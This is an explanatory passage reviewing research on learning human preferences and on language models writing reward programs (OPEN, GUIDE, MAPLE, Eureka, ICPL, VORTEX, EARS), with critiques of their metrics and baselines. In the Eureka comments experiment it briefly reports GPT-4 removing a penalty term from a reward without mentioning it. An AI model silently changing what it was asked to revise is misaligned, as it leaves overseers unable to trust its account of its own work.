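Handa and colleagues recruited between 39 and 48 people on Prolific for each version of the method. Participants answered questions for five minutes, with no fixed number of questions, and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles.

| Questions | Predictions | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN's, in ordinary words | Bayesian model | 44 |
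| OPEN's, in ordinary words | GPT-4 | 44 |
| OPEN's, as bare lists of feature values | Bayesian model | 39 |
| GPT-4's own comparisons | Bayesian model | 48 |
| GPT-4's own comparisons | GPT-4 | 41 |
| GPT-4's own open-ended questions | GPT-4 | 39 |

The version in the first row improved its predictions the most. GPT-4 made worse use of the same answers, and its comparisons were less informative than OPEN's. GPT-4's open-ended questions, a method from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, worked far better than comparisons when GPT-4 also made the predictions. They still did not work as well as the full method. Participants who had to interpret the feature values themselves conveyed their preferences significantly less accurately, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

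The score in these comparisons is the gain in accuracy since before the first question, added up over the conversation. It favors fast learning but doesn't show how often the final predictions were right. The study didn't test GPT-4's list of topics against any other list. Even the version without verbal questions used that list, so the results support the Bayesian model and the plain wording more than the features.

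Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten topics by importance. Predictions based on these rankings were less accurate than those based on OPEN's learned weights, and the researchers conclude that people's rankings are a poor guide to their preferences. That conclusion may be too harsh on the participants, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart two topics are. OPEN's own weights also predicted less well once the researchers reduced them to a ranking. Ranking topics by importance also doesn't distinguish a topic someone loves from one they avoid, since both could be important to them.

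### A concern that isn't on the list

Suppose a reader avoids upsetting news and has no opinion about politics or food. GPT-4 was prompted for topics, so its list has no feature for how upsetting an article is. When the program compares politics with food, the politics article that GPT-4 invents is usually more upsetting, so she picks food in eight questions out of ten.

Suppose the program considers three equally probable possibilities: her weight on food is 2 higher than her weight on politics, the weights are equal, or it is 2 lower. After ten questions, the probability that she prefers food is 0.84. After 20 questions with the same proportion of answers, it is 0.97. After 40 it is 0.999, so the program is almost certain of a preference she doesn't have. If she were offered a cheerful article about an election and a grim one about famine, the program would predict an 88% chance that she'd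 choose the one about famine.

If upsetting articles were equally common in both topics, her answers would split evenly. After ten questions, the program would correctly conclude, with 97% probability, that she is indifferent between politics and food, but it couldn't distinguish her from a reader who is happy with any article.

The probabilities describe uncertainty about the weights assuming that the list of features is complete. With more answers, the probabilities concentrate on whichever candidate weights predict the answers best, even if none predict them well. More answers can't add a weight for a feature missing from the list.

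OPEN only lets the reader choose an option, so she can't add a feature, and the list of features stays fixed throughout the conversation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could look for new features as the model's uncertainty increases. Uncertainty about the weights would be a poor trigger, because it usually falls as answers come in. A better trigger would be the reader repeatedly contradicting confident predictions, much as Bobu and colleagues' robot detects corrections that its features can't explain. Even that check could miss the problem here, because the program predicts that she will choose food 88% of the time, which is close to the 80% of the time she does.

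The prompt also included an instruction for GPT-4 to omit features "for which the user's preference would be obvious". This saves questions, since few readers need to be asked whether they want accurate news. But a recommender that optimised only for the ten weighted features could choose less accurate articles because they matched the user's preferred topics better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns this kind of omission from the reward.

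### How often do the lists fall short?

Handa and colleagues don't report how often participants cared about something outside the ten topics, though their survey results suggest that some may have. People who had answered GPT-4's own comparisons thought the questions covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped significantly after they saw the test articles. People may be unable to judge whether a list is complete until they have real choices in front of them.

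Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who based their decisions partly on features that the learner lacked. As more features were missing, the learner's accuracy fell, and so did the advantage of well-chosen questions over random ones. An incomplete list of features therefore also undermines the main reason for using a method like OPEN, which is to learn more from each question.

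*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) reran OPEN with a newer language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which listed ten features of investments. Simulated investors of five types each answered 15 rounds of questions, and after every round each method recommended one of 75 portfolios. *GUIDE* scored each recommendation by its regret relative to the investor's best portfolio.

| Method | Regret after 1 round | After 5 | After 15 |
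|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, fixed dimensions, no survey data | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, with survey data and new dimensions | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

GUIDE builds its dimensions from measured properties of the portfolios, such as volatility and fees. Tiwari and colleagues treat the gap between the first two rows as the advantage of such dimensions over ones that a language model makes up. But the test favours GUIDE, because the simulated investors' true preferences were also weighted sums of measured properties. OPEN also reduced each portfolio to ten yes-or-no features, so some of its regret could come from coarse features rather than missing ones.

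A more informative comparison is between two versions of GUIDE, both with survey data, only one of which could add dimensions during the conversation. Adding dimensions helped most when the investor had unusual concerns. For an investor who cared about sustainability, it raised the share of the initial regret removed per round, up to the method's best round, from 1.4% to 24.4%. The share rose from 3.4% to 28.1% for an investor who cared about geographic breadth, but only from 6.3% to 7.5% for a conservative retiree. Asking more questions about the original dimensions was evidently a poor substitute for adding the missing ones.

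Coverage is hard to measure without fixing people's concerns in advance. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model give reasons for choosing each of two options and condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions. These captured about 14–17% of the variation between the options' embeddings for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for language model responses. Much of that variation may not matter to anyone, so the low percentages don't necessarily mean poor coverage. The best possible sets of the same size would have captured only about twice as much in the first three domains, but about seven times as much for the responses.

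An easy improvement would be to show the language model the options users will choose between. OPEN's list came from a description of the task alone, whereas *FaST* (2025) puts a questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, with all the possible responses, into GPT-4o's prompt and asks which features distinguish the responses. The model should then be less likely to miss a difference that recurs throughout the questionnaire. But the prompt doesn't include any particular user's choices, so the model could still leave out an uncommon concern.

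### Letting people answer in words

If people can explain themselves, they can say more than a choice between two options allows. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, combine comparisons with instructions and explanations:

P(w given choices and words) ∝ P(choices given w) × P(w given words)

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry model. The second gives a higher probability to weights closer to those a language model proposes. The language model proposes several sets of weights based on what the person has said, for example that they want a safe, scenic drive and aren't in a hurry.

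In a simulated household task, after five answers from the person, learning from comparisons alone predicted 82% of new choices. MAPLE predicted 92% with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 83% with GPT-4o-mini. But with GPT-4o-mini the resulting behaviour was much worse than with comparisons alone. It fell short of the best possible behaviour by 3.90, compared with 1.40 for comparisons alone. GPT-4o-mini had inferred badly wrong weights from some of the instructions. Using instructions can therefore save many questions, but misreading them can lead to worse behaviour than using comparisons alone.

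MAPLE also lets people skip hard questions and uses a language model to predict which ones they could answer. The questions that would teach the program most tend to be close calls, which are also hard for the person. In a route-planning test, simulated people could answer about 64% of all questions but only 43% of those chosen for being most uncertain. Filtering with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the lower figure to 58%.

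The list of features remained fixed. The route planner had ten, including time, safety and scenery, and Mahmud and colleagues call concerns that the list can't express "beyond the scope" of the paper. They suggest prompting the language model to add features when it proposes weights, but they didn't test this. Newer work also assumes a fixed list. The web agent in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) has a complete catalogue of attributes and chooses which of the user's preferences to ask about. Its score for finding gaps counts unknown values of listed attributes, so it can't detect an attribute missing from the catalogue.

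*BED-LLM* (2025) uses paragraphs, instead of a list, to describe the tastes in films that a person might have. The program chooses questions that should best distinguish between these candidates. It made better recommendations for 200 simulated people than a language model that simply asked questions. The paragraphs can describe any aspect of taste, but the program can consider only tastes that the language model writes down.

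GUIDE comes closest to a version of OPEN with an open list. When a person types a statement, a language model scores it against the existing dimensions, flags any concept that matches none of them, and proposes a new dimension that combines measured properties. The program accepts the proposal only if it uses at least one measured property, adds something new and doesn't combine properties that pull in opposite directions. An investor who objects to weapons manufacturers could therefore add that concern only if some measured property of the portfolios reflects it. Otherwise, the developer would have to collect more data.

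Claude Sonnet 5 simulated all of GUIDE's investors and was given each investor's weights, so it didn't have to recall what mattered from memory. Real people forget some of what matters to them, as Bond and colleagues' business students did when they listed their objectives. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a paper on helping people specify what they want in a feed, concludes that open-ended questions aren't enough and that a system should also offer candidate dimensions, examples and contrasts.

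Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a partial form of this with real people, 450 judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. After a choice, the program displayed what it had inferred, and participants could confirm, remove or change each inference. Their edits improved predictions of later choices. But participants could edit only the dimensions the language model had found and could not add others.

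## Eureka and reward programs written by language models

OPEN and GUIDE use people's answers to work out how much each feature matters. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) instead has a language model write the complete reward program, including the features, their weights and how they combine. A simulated robot then trains with the program, and the program is judged by a score for the robot's behaviour.

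Two other methods from 2023 had similar aims. Text2Reward also generates reward code. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, by Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, one language model describes the desired motion by filling in a template, and a second turns the description into calls to reward functions that engineers have already written. The features are therefore limited to those the engineers provided, whereas Eureka can use any feature the model can compute from the simulator's variables.

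### How the search works

1. The program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's source code that shows what a reward can measure.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. A simulated robot learns the task from scratch with each working program.
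4. A task metric scores the trained robots, and the search keeps the program behind the best one.
5. The search summarises that robot's training by listing the value of every reward term at ten points, along with the metric and the length of the attempts.
6. GPT-4 reads the best program and its summary, then writes 16 revised programs.

Eureka runs five separate searches of five rounds each, generating 400 programs per task in total. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

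The summary shows GPT-4 which reward terms change during training. In one run, the humanoid's speed term rose from 1 to 204, while its posture term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 rescaled both. For the same behaviour, the new values would be about 2.9 for speed and 1.1 for posture, so speed no longer overwhelmed posture. GPT-4 also added a penalty for using energy, which nobody had asked for. The humanoid's score on the metric rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

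When Ma and colleagues reduced the summary to the metric alone, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Revising programs also worked better than writing more first drafts, with two rounds of 16 programs outperforming a single round of 32.

### A reward with three terms

The code below is a shortened version of a reward that GPT-4 wrote and revised for a simulated hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation.

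```python
rotation  = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
closeness = exp(-10 * fingertip_distance)
spin      = exp(-5 * (spin_speed - 0.5)) if spin_speed > 0.5 else 0

reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin
```

| Term | What it is meant to measure | Numbers that GPT-4 guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | How well the object's orientation matches the target | Weight 0.5, steepness 30 |
| Closeness | How near the closest fingertip is to the object | Weight 0.3, steepness 10 |
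| Spin | Whether the object is turning too fast | Weight −0.2, steepness 5, threshold 0.5 |

All three weights are guesses, made without any data about people's preferences. In ALGAE, demonstrations determine the weights. The numbers inside the terms are also guesses, and they matter as much as the weights. For example, at a rotation error of 0.1, raising the steepness from 20, GPT-4's first choice, to 30 lowers the rotation term from 0.14 to 0.05.

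The spin term's name is misleading, because its penalty shrinks as the speed rises above 0.5. The penalty is 0.2 just above that speed, 0.016 at a speed of 1, and almost zero at a speed of 2. The hand can therefore avoid it by turning the object slowly or very fast. The rotation term is also flawed. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and reversing all four signs describes the same orientation, but the formula would then give the largest possible error.

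Neither mistake necessarily lowers the score. In another run on the same task, GPT-4 added a spin penalty with the same backwards shape, and the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each score came from a single training run, so the gain may be noise, or turning the object quickly may help. Either way, the search checks only the metric, so it had no signal that the term needed correcting.

One term in a reward can also far outweigh the others even when the program adds them as though they counted equally. GPT-4's best program for opening a cabinet drawer adds three terms. Two of them, for the gripper's position and its grasp, can't exceed 1. The third is e raised to 20 times the distance the drawer has moved, which comes to about 2,440 when the task counts as done, so the robot is rewarded almost entirely for opening the drawer.

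### The comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. The human baseline was each task's original reward, written by the researchers who designed the task.

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Eureka matched or beat the human reward |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac (walking, balancing, flying, handling objects) | 9 | 9 |
| Dexterity (two robot hands working together) | 20 | 15 |
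| Total | 29 | 24 (83%) |

The paper's abstract says that Eureka "outperforms" human experts on 83% of the tasks, but the 24 include ties.

The paper also reports an average improvement of 52%, based on a normalised score:

score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. If that gives 2, the human reward gives 6 and Eureka gives 8, Eureka's score is 1.5, an improvement of 50%. Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. The upper limit keeps a few very high scores, such as the drawer program's 11.98, from dominating the average, but the lower limit hides how bad the worst failures were.

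Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on easy tasks and much worse on hard ones, even though its fixed set of reward terms included parts of the human-written rewards. It was already behind after Eureka's first round, when both had produced the same number of programs, so the fixed set probably limited its performance.

Eureka's results date from 2023 and used the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Replacing it with the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered the scores, which suggests that current models would raise them. Newer systems have reportedly outperformed Eureka on simulated humanoid locomotion. A stronger model should make fewer coding mistakes, but it would still choose programs by whatever metric it was given.

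### How good is the human baseline?

Some of the human-written rewards were poor. In a task where two hands have to hold a kettle and a bucket and pour water, the human reward led to success 11% of the time. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka that reward as its first program, one round of revision raised the success rate to 91%. The benchmark's designers needed a reward that made the task usable and may have had little reason to look for the best one.

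Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that experts overfit their rewards. An expert who keeps adjusting a reward until the robot learns may end up with one that works only for a particular learning algorithm and its settings. Ma and colleagues report that 92% of the researchers and practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey designed rewards by manual trial and error, and that 89% said the results were suboptimal. One of the human rewards in Eureka's comparison still contains several terms that its writer commented out.

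Overfitting should have helped the human rewards here, because every method used the same learning algorithm with settings tuned to those rewards. But Eureka's programs could be just as overfitted, because it makes 400 attempts per task and picks the program that does best on the same metric later used in the comparison. Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka in a second simulator, where it again beat the human reward (7.68 against 5.92). They ran a new search there, however, so the result doesn't show whether a finished program would still work well with a different simulator or algorithm.

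A fairer test of GPT-4's contribution would give the human reward the same 400 attempts, using an ordinary search to adjust its numbers. Ma and colleagues suspect that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at turning it into a reward. They base this on Eureka doing better when it started from a human reward than from nothing, on every task where they compared the two. If they are right, much of Eureka's advantage could come from tuning.

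### Where the metric comes from

Experts supplied the metric for all 29 tasks. A metric is much easier to write than a reward because it only has to detect success, not guide a robot towards it. Some of these metrics detect success only crudely. In the kettle task, the hands are meant to pour water into the bucket, but the metric counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, even if no water comes out.

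The metric can also make up for a bad task description, because GPT-4 reads the description but the search keeps whichever reward programs satisfy the metric. In the DoorOpenInward task, the official description is for the hands to close an open door, but the metric requires the door's handles to be more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the door is open.

GPT-4 can add a reward term for something the metric doesn't measure, as it did with the humanoid's energy use, but the term will last only if it doesn't lower the score. The prompt also forbids variables that aren't in the simulator's code, so if the code doesn't track how hard a hand grips, no reward program can penalise crushing the object.

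### Comments instead of a metric

Ma and colleagues ran a separate experiment for cases where the metric leaves something out. They replaced the automatic summary with comments on the humanoid's behaviour to teach it to run, and used one program per round.

The first reward program made the humanoid do a squat jump. After a comment, the humanoid alternated its legs but walked like a duck, with its torso close to the ground. With the next version, it hopped on one foot. In the round after that, GPT-4 removed the penalty for a low torso without mentioning it, and the commenter asked GPT-4 to restore it.

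Twenty students who weren't involved in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid trained with Eureka's best metric-driven reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with comments, although it was slower. The metric measured only forward speed, so the preference suggests that it left out something people care about, such as a stable gait.

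This evidence is limited because the students compared only one pair of videos for one task. The researchers also seem to have written the comments themselves. They kept the wording colloquial so that no expertise would be needed, but whoever asked to restore the penalty had noticed that a term was missing from the program. Someone who only watched the videos would not have known to ask for it until the duck walk returned.

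The comments also left a serious coding error in place. The final program's penalty for having both feet off the ground reads entries 54 and 55 of the humanoid's state. According to the simulator code printed in the paper, those are forces on two joints, and the force sensors start at entry 75. The program then adds up the result over all the humanoids training in parallel and subtracts the same total from each one's reward, so the penalty can't discourage any particular humanoid from jumping. People liked the behaviour anyway, so their approval is weak evidence that the terms measure what they are named for.

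### Ranking videos

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the metric with people's choices. GPT-4 writes six working reward programs, a robot trains with each, and a person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the two corresponding programs, a record of how their terms behaved, and the changes between earlier winners. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. Each round takes nine comparisons, five to find the best of six and four to find the worst of the rest. The final choice takes four more, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49.

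In the main tests, software ranked the reward programs by the task metric. GPT-4 saw which programs had won and lost, but not the metric's values. The method still did about as well as a version of Eureka that saw the values and wrote the same number of programs per round, six. On the seven harder tasks, the method beat others that learn a reward from scratch, even when those had 15,000 comparisons. It needed far fewer comparisons, but the rankings were perfectly consistent and came from the expert-written metric, so this shows that GPT-4 can manage with less information from the metric.

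Real people were less reliable. Five volunteers ranked videos for five of the tasks. The paper defines each score below as the highest task metric value from five experiments, so higher is better.

| Task | No feedback | Volunteers' rankings | Rankings from the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 11.14 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 8.39 | 9.23 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 10.74 | 13.23 |
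| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 24.13 | 25.03 |

The best scores with volunteers' feedback were higher than the best scores without it on all five tasks, but Yu and colleagues claim an improvement on only three, which is sensible given how much the runs varied. They left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing speed commands, because people couldn't tell from a video whether the robot was obeying, so their rankings couldn't have reflected it.

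The most interesting test, making a humanoid jump like a person, had no metric. Without feedback, the robot usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which got it off the ground but looked odd. In the first round, the volunteer passed over a robot that did this and picked one that tried to jump with both legs but never left the floor. Selecting by height would have eliminated that robot. Later versions bent both legs and lowered the upper body before jumping, and 17 out of 20 other volunteers preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback.

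The person never has to name a feature or read code, so this is much easier than commenting on programs. The main drawback is that each round requires training six new robots, so people wait several hours for the next set of videos.

### Sharing out a limited number of phone calls

People can usually agree on what counts as success for a robot, but agreement is harder when the reward determines who gets help. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers phone some of those who might stop listening. There are far more mothers than the workers can call. ARMMAN's existing system chooses whom to call so that as many mothers as possible keep listening, but the staff may want to prioritize a particular group.

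In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let users say in a sentence which mothers to prioritize. Google's Gemini Pro takes the request and a list of the mothers' recorded characteristics, then writes a reward. A simulation shows how the benefits would be distributed by characteristics such as age, income and education. The search needs no metric because Gemini picks the reward whose distribution best fits the request. It then uses that reward as an example for the next round.

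The researchers wrote 16 requests and a ground-truth reward for each. They simulated the programme with data from 7,668 mothers and scored the results from 0 (calling mothers at random) to 1 (training on the ground-truth reward). Gemini's rewards averaged 0.87 at the first attempt and 0.93 after revision, compared with 0.57 for the existing reward, which treats every mother equally.

The request about older mothers shows how much a sentence leaves open. These are the rewards for keeping one mother listening, in an example from the paper:

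| Reward function | Mother in the oldest group | Any other mother | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' ground truth | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Gemini's first attempt | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini's revision | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Gemini's reward used the right feature, but its weights were far from the researchers' and the revision moved them further away. The sentence didn't specify how strongly to favour older mothers, so the factor of 21 was the researchers' interpretation. Someone at ARMMAN might have thought 1.2 was closer to what they meant.

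Over many runs of this request, the revised rewards included 84% of the ground-truth features, and 54% of the features they used were correct. Results were worse for vague requests. In one, the researchers used "technically challenged" to describe mothers who use a husband's or relative's phone. Gemini first chose women who couldn't read, used a husband's phone or preferred evening calls, then switched to women who used a husband's phone and were affiliated with certain health organisations. The resulting policies still scored reasonably well, and Behari and colleagues suggest that the wrong features may have been correlated with the right ones. That correlation could disappear in another region, and women selected by the wrong feature would then get calls meant for others.

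### Keeping the old objective in the reward

A generated reward can throw away an objective that an organisation spent years working out. Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the original task reward and have a language model write only an extra term:

R = R_task + R_generated(z)

Here z is a mother's characteristics, and the generated term is a small bonus or penalty for calling her. After each round, the model receives the changes in total task reward and in the target group's share of calls, then adjusts the bonuses. Staff don't have to choose a weight between the two aims.

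Xiong and Tambe compared VORTEX with the older Decision-Language Model over five rounds in a simulation with 800 mothers, using the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. VORTEX lost some task reward at first and then stayed steady while the target group's share rose. The Decision-Language Model's results varied widely, and its task reward collapsed at one point. Keeping the original reward in the sum seems to make the system more stable, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of performance, since a large enough bonus could still outweigh that reward.

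The method can also go much further than requested. Low-income mothers got 22% of the calls under the original reward and 75% with the preference for them, even though the preferences were worded as "slightly prefer" and the prompt set a target of 50%.

Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy could improve one aim without hurting the other. The proof assumes that the verbal feedback points in the right direction on average, which the paper's log gives some reason to doubt. In a run that favoured older mothers, their share reached 53.3%. The feedback included both a statement that the 50% target had been met and a recommendation to raise the bonus "to reach 50% coverage". The model returned exactly the same bonuses, but the next round's task reward was still 14.2 lower, so some of the changes interpreted in the feedback are noise.

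Even if the proof applies, someone still has to choose between Pareto-optimal allocations, and people may disagree about which is best. For example, giving low-income mothers 50% of the calls and giving them 75% could both be Pareto-optimal. In VORTEX, the choice depends on how the request is worded and how the model interprets it. Xiong and Tambe tested six preferences one at a time, and Behari and colleagues also gave their system one request at a time. Neither study included two people who wanted the same calls to go to different mothers.

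## Setting weights on proposed features without running the environment

Eureka trains a simulated robot with every reward program it tries, which is impractical when each run is slow, expensive or dangerous. A government, for example, can't try 400 lockdown policies on a city to find out which reward works best. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method for specifying reinforcement learning (RL) rewards in such cases. As in OPEN, a language model proposes the features. A program then sets their weights by collecting preferences between invented outcomes.

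Setting the weights well matters because they are often the main difference between generated rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write rewards for a racing game. When they retuned each reward's weights to match the best reward, the average correlation with it was almost 1. GPT-4o had therefore written much the same features each time, but with different weights. They leave better weight tuning as an open problem.

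### Two language models agree on the features

In the first stage of EARS, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator, with Gemini 3 Pro used for both in the experiments. The stakeholder model receives a short description of the task, Python code listing what the environment records and, optionally, a description of the objectives. Following a fixed series of prompts, the two models list objectives that people might have, drop those they can't measure from the recorded data, and write the rest as Python functions.

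For the lockdown task, the environment records 312 numbers at each step. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the conversation reduces these to three features: the fraction of the population in critical condition, the severity of current restrictions, and hospital capacity. The prompt specifies a "small set" of features but not how many.

The second stage also needs a likely range for each feature's total. The stakeholder model gives a range for one step, and another call to the language model multiplies it by the number of steps. A feature between 0 and 1 therefore has a total between 0 and 192 over the 192 steps of a lockdown run. A feature that doesn't add up over time, such as whether a patient has died, keeps its original range.

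The measurability check can leave out features that matter. For example, the models will drop children's schooling if the data contain nothing about it. The method has no step in which a person checks the finished list.

### Imagined lockdowns

An imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals with no states or actions. These totals are enough to predict a preference because a linear reward depends only on them. The two trajectories in a question differ in at most two features. The program draws the totals for those features at random from their ranges and sets all the others to zero so that there is less to compare.

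Suppose the program is comparing a strict lockdown with a loose one. The weights affect which lockdown has the higher reward only through their ratio, so we can fix the weight on critical cases at −10. Suppose also that earlier answers have narrowed the weight on severity to between −0.2 and −0.05.

| Imagined lockdown | Critical cases, total | Severity, total | Reward if severity weighs −0.05 | Reward if it weighs −0.1 | Reward if it weighs −0.2 |
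|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5 | 150 | −12.5 | −20 | −35 |
| Loose | 1.5 | 40 | −17 | −19 | −23 |

On an average step, about 0.26% of the population is critically ill in the strict lockdown and 0.78% in the loose one. The strict lockdown leads by 4.5 at one end of the range of weights and trails by 12 at the other. Because the winner depends on the weight, the program adds the two margins to give the pair a score of 16.5. If the loose lockdown had a total of 5 for critical cases, the strict one would win at every remaining weight, and the pair would score zero. The program samples many pairs and shows the highest-scoring one to a labeller, either a person or a language model.

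The two rewards are equal when severity has a weight of −0.091, so if the labeller picks the loose lockdown, the weight must be below that. This leaves a range of −0.2 to −0.091, which the next question narrows again.

Random questions would be far less useful. If both totals range from 0 to 192 and the true weights are −10 and −0.1, the lockdown with fewer critical cases has the higher reward in more than 99% of random pairs, so the answers give almost no information about how to trade critical cases against severity.

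This version of EARS assumes the labeller never makes a mistake and looks for weights consistent with every answer. A second version uses the Bradley–Terry model to allow for mistakes. It trains ten small networks on the answers so far, has the labeller compare the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most, and at the end fits one set of linear weights to all the answers.

The difference matters when the two options have close scores, as they do here. If the true severity weight is −0.1, the loose lockdown scores only 1 higher, so a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the strict one 27% of the time. In the error-free version, a single such answer would permanently rule out the true weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose the error-free version for labels from a language model, and they reduce this risk by asking the model about each pair three times and taking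 the majority answer.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score a learned reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. The coefficient measures how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's. Researchers can also use a ground-truth reward's ranking in place of the person's.

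Suppose EARS settles on a severity weight of −0.15 when the true weight is −0.1. The table gives both rewards for four lockdowns.

| Lockdown | Critical cases, total | Severity, total | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and early | 0.3 | 60 | −9 | −12 |
| Long and strict | 0.5 | 150 | −20 | −27.5 |
| Light | 1.8 | 40 | −22 | −24 |
| None | 4 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The two rewards rank five pairs the same way and reverse the sixth, which compares the strict lockdown with the light one. The coefficient is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs: (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. It is 1 if all pairs are ranked the same way, −1 if all are reversed, and 0 if there are equal numbers of each.

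The full formula, which is Kendall's tau-b from statistics, also handles ties:

coefficient = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂))

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in the opposite order, T₁ is the number tied only under the learned reward, and T₂ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Unlike normalised reward, the coefficient detects mistakes anywhere in the ranking, but it counts them all equally. In a driving example, Muslimani and colleagues describe a reward that ranks a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash above leaving the car parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The reward agrees with the person on the other five pairs, so it also scores 0.67, although its one mistake is dangerous.

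The trajectories also have to be varied, or the score may miss errors in situations they don't cover. The number of preferences needed seems to depend on the task. In a small grid game, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. In Gran Turismo, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues used the coefficient to predict which of two trained drivers a vision-language model would prefer. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only when they computed it from about 100 preferences.

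The coefficient can also guide people who set weights by hand. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained with the final weights touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient after each change, and 20% of the time otherwise (p = 0.042). With five people in one group and six in the other, the size of the gain is very uncertain. People still adjusted the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient, compared with 50 without it, which is a good reason to automate the tuning.

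### Pandemic, glucose and traffic tests

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of autonomous vehicles on a highway. Each task had two ground-truth rewards from earlier research. The researchers computed the coefficient on 500 trajectories collected at various points while training an agent on the ground-truth reward.

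The main rival was direct prompting, in which Gemini 3 writes a complete reward without any trial runs. It had one of three levels of guidance:

- no description of what the stakeholder wants;
- a realistic description, of the kind a careful stakeholder could write;
- a very detailed description, written by a language model that had seen the ground-truth code.

The very detailed description often didn't help. For the first glucose reward, alignment was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one. Direct prompting with the detailed description also failed to produce a well-aligned version of the first reward in each of the other two tasks. But the detailed description raised alignment by more than 0.6 for the second glucose reward, and from 0.67 to a perfect 1.00 for the second traffic reward, which is just the average speed of all the vehicles.

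The detailed descriptions state how to trade one term against another but omit many of the numbers inside the terms. The first glucose description calls for a "non-linear transformation" of blood sugar without giving the formula. The first traffic description mentions a target speed, a minimum gap and a comfort limit but gives no values for them. Gemini had to guess these numbers, as GPT-4 did in Eureka. The poor scores may therefore reflect gaps in the descriptions as much as the model's ability to follow them.

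For a like-for-like comparison, a language model read the same descriptions and labelled the preferences for EARS.

| Ground-truth reward | Direct prompting, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, first | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
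| Glucose, second | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, first | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, second | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The clearest gain was for the first glucose reward, where the gap was 0.58. That is large even though each figure is an average of only three runs and the standard error for direct prompting with the realistic description was 0.29. Most of the other differences are small.

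EARS did worse than direct prompting on the first traffic reward with the realistic description. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because this reward drops to zero after a collision, whatever the vehicles' speed and spacing. Code can express such a rule with a single condition, while a weighted sum of separate totals can only approximate it.

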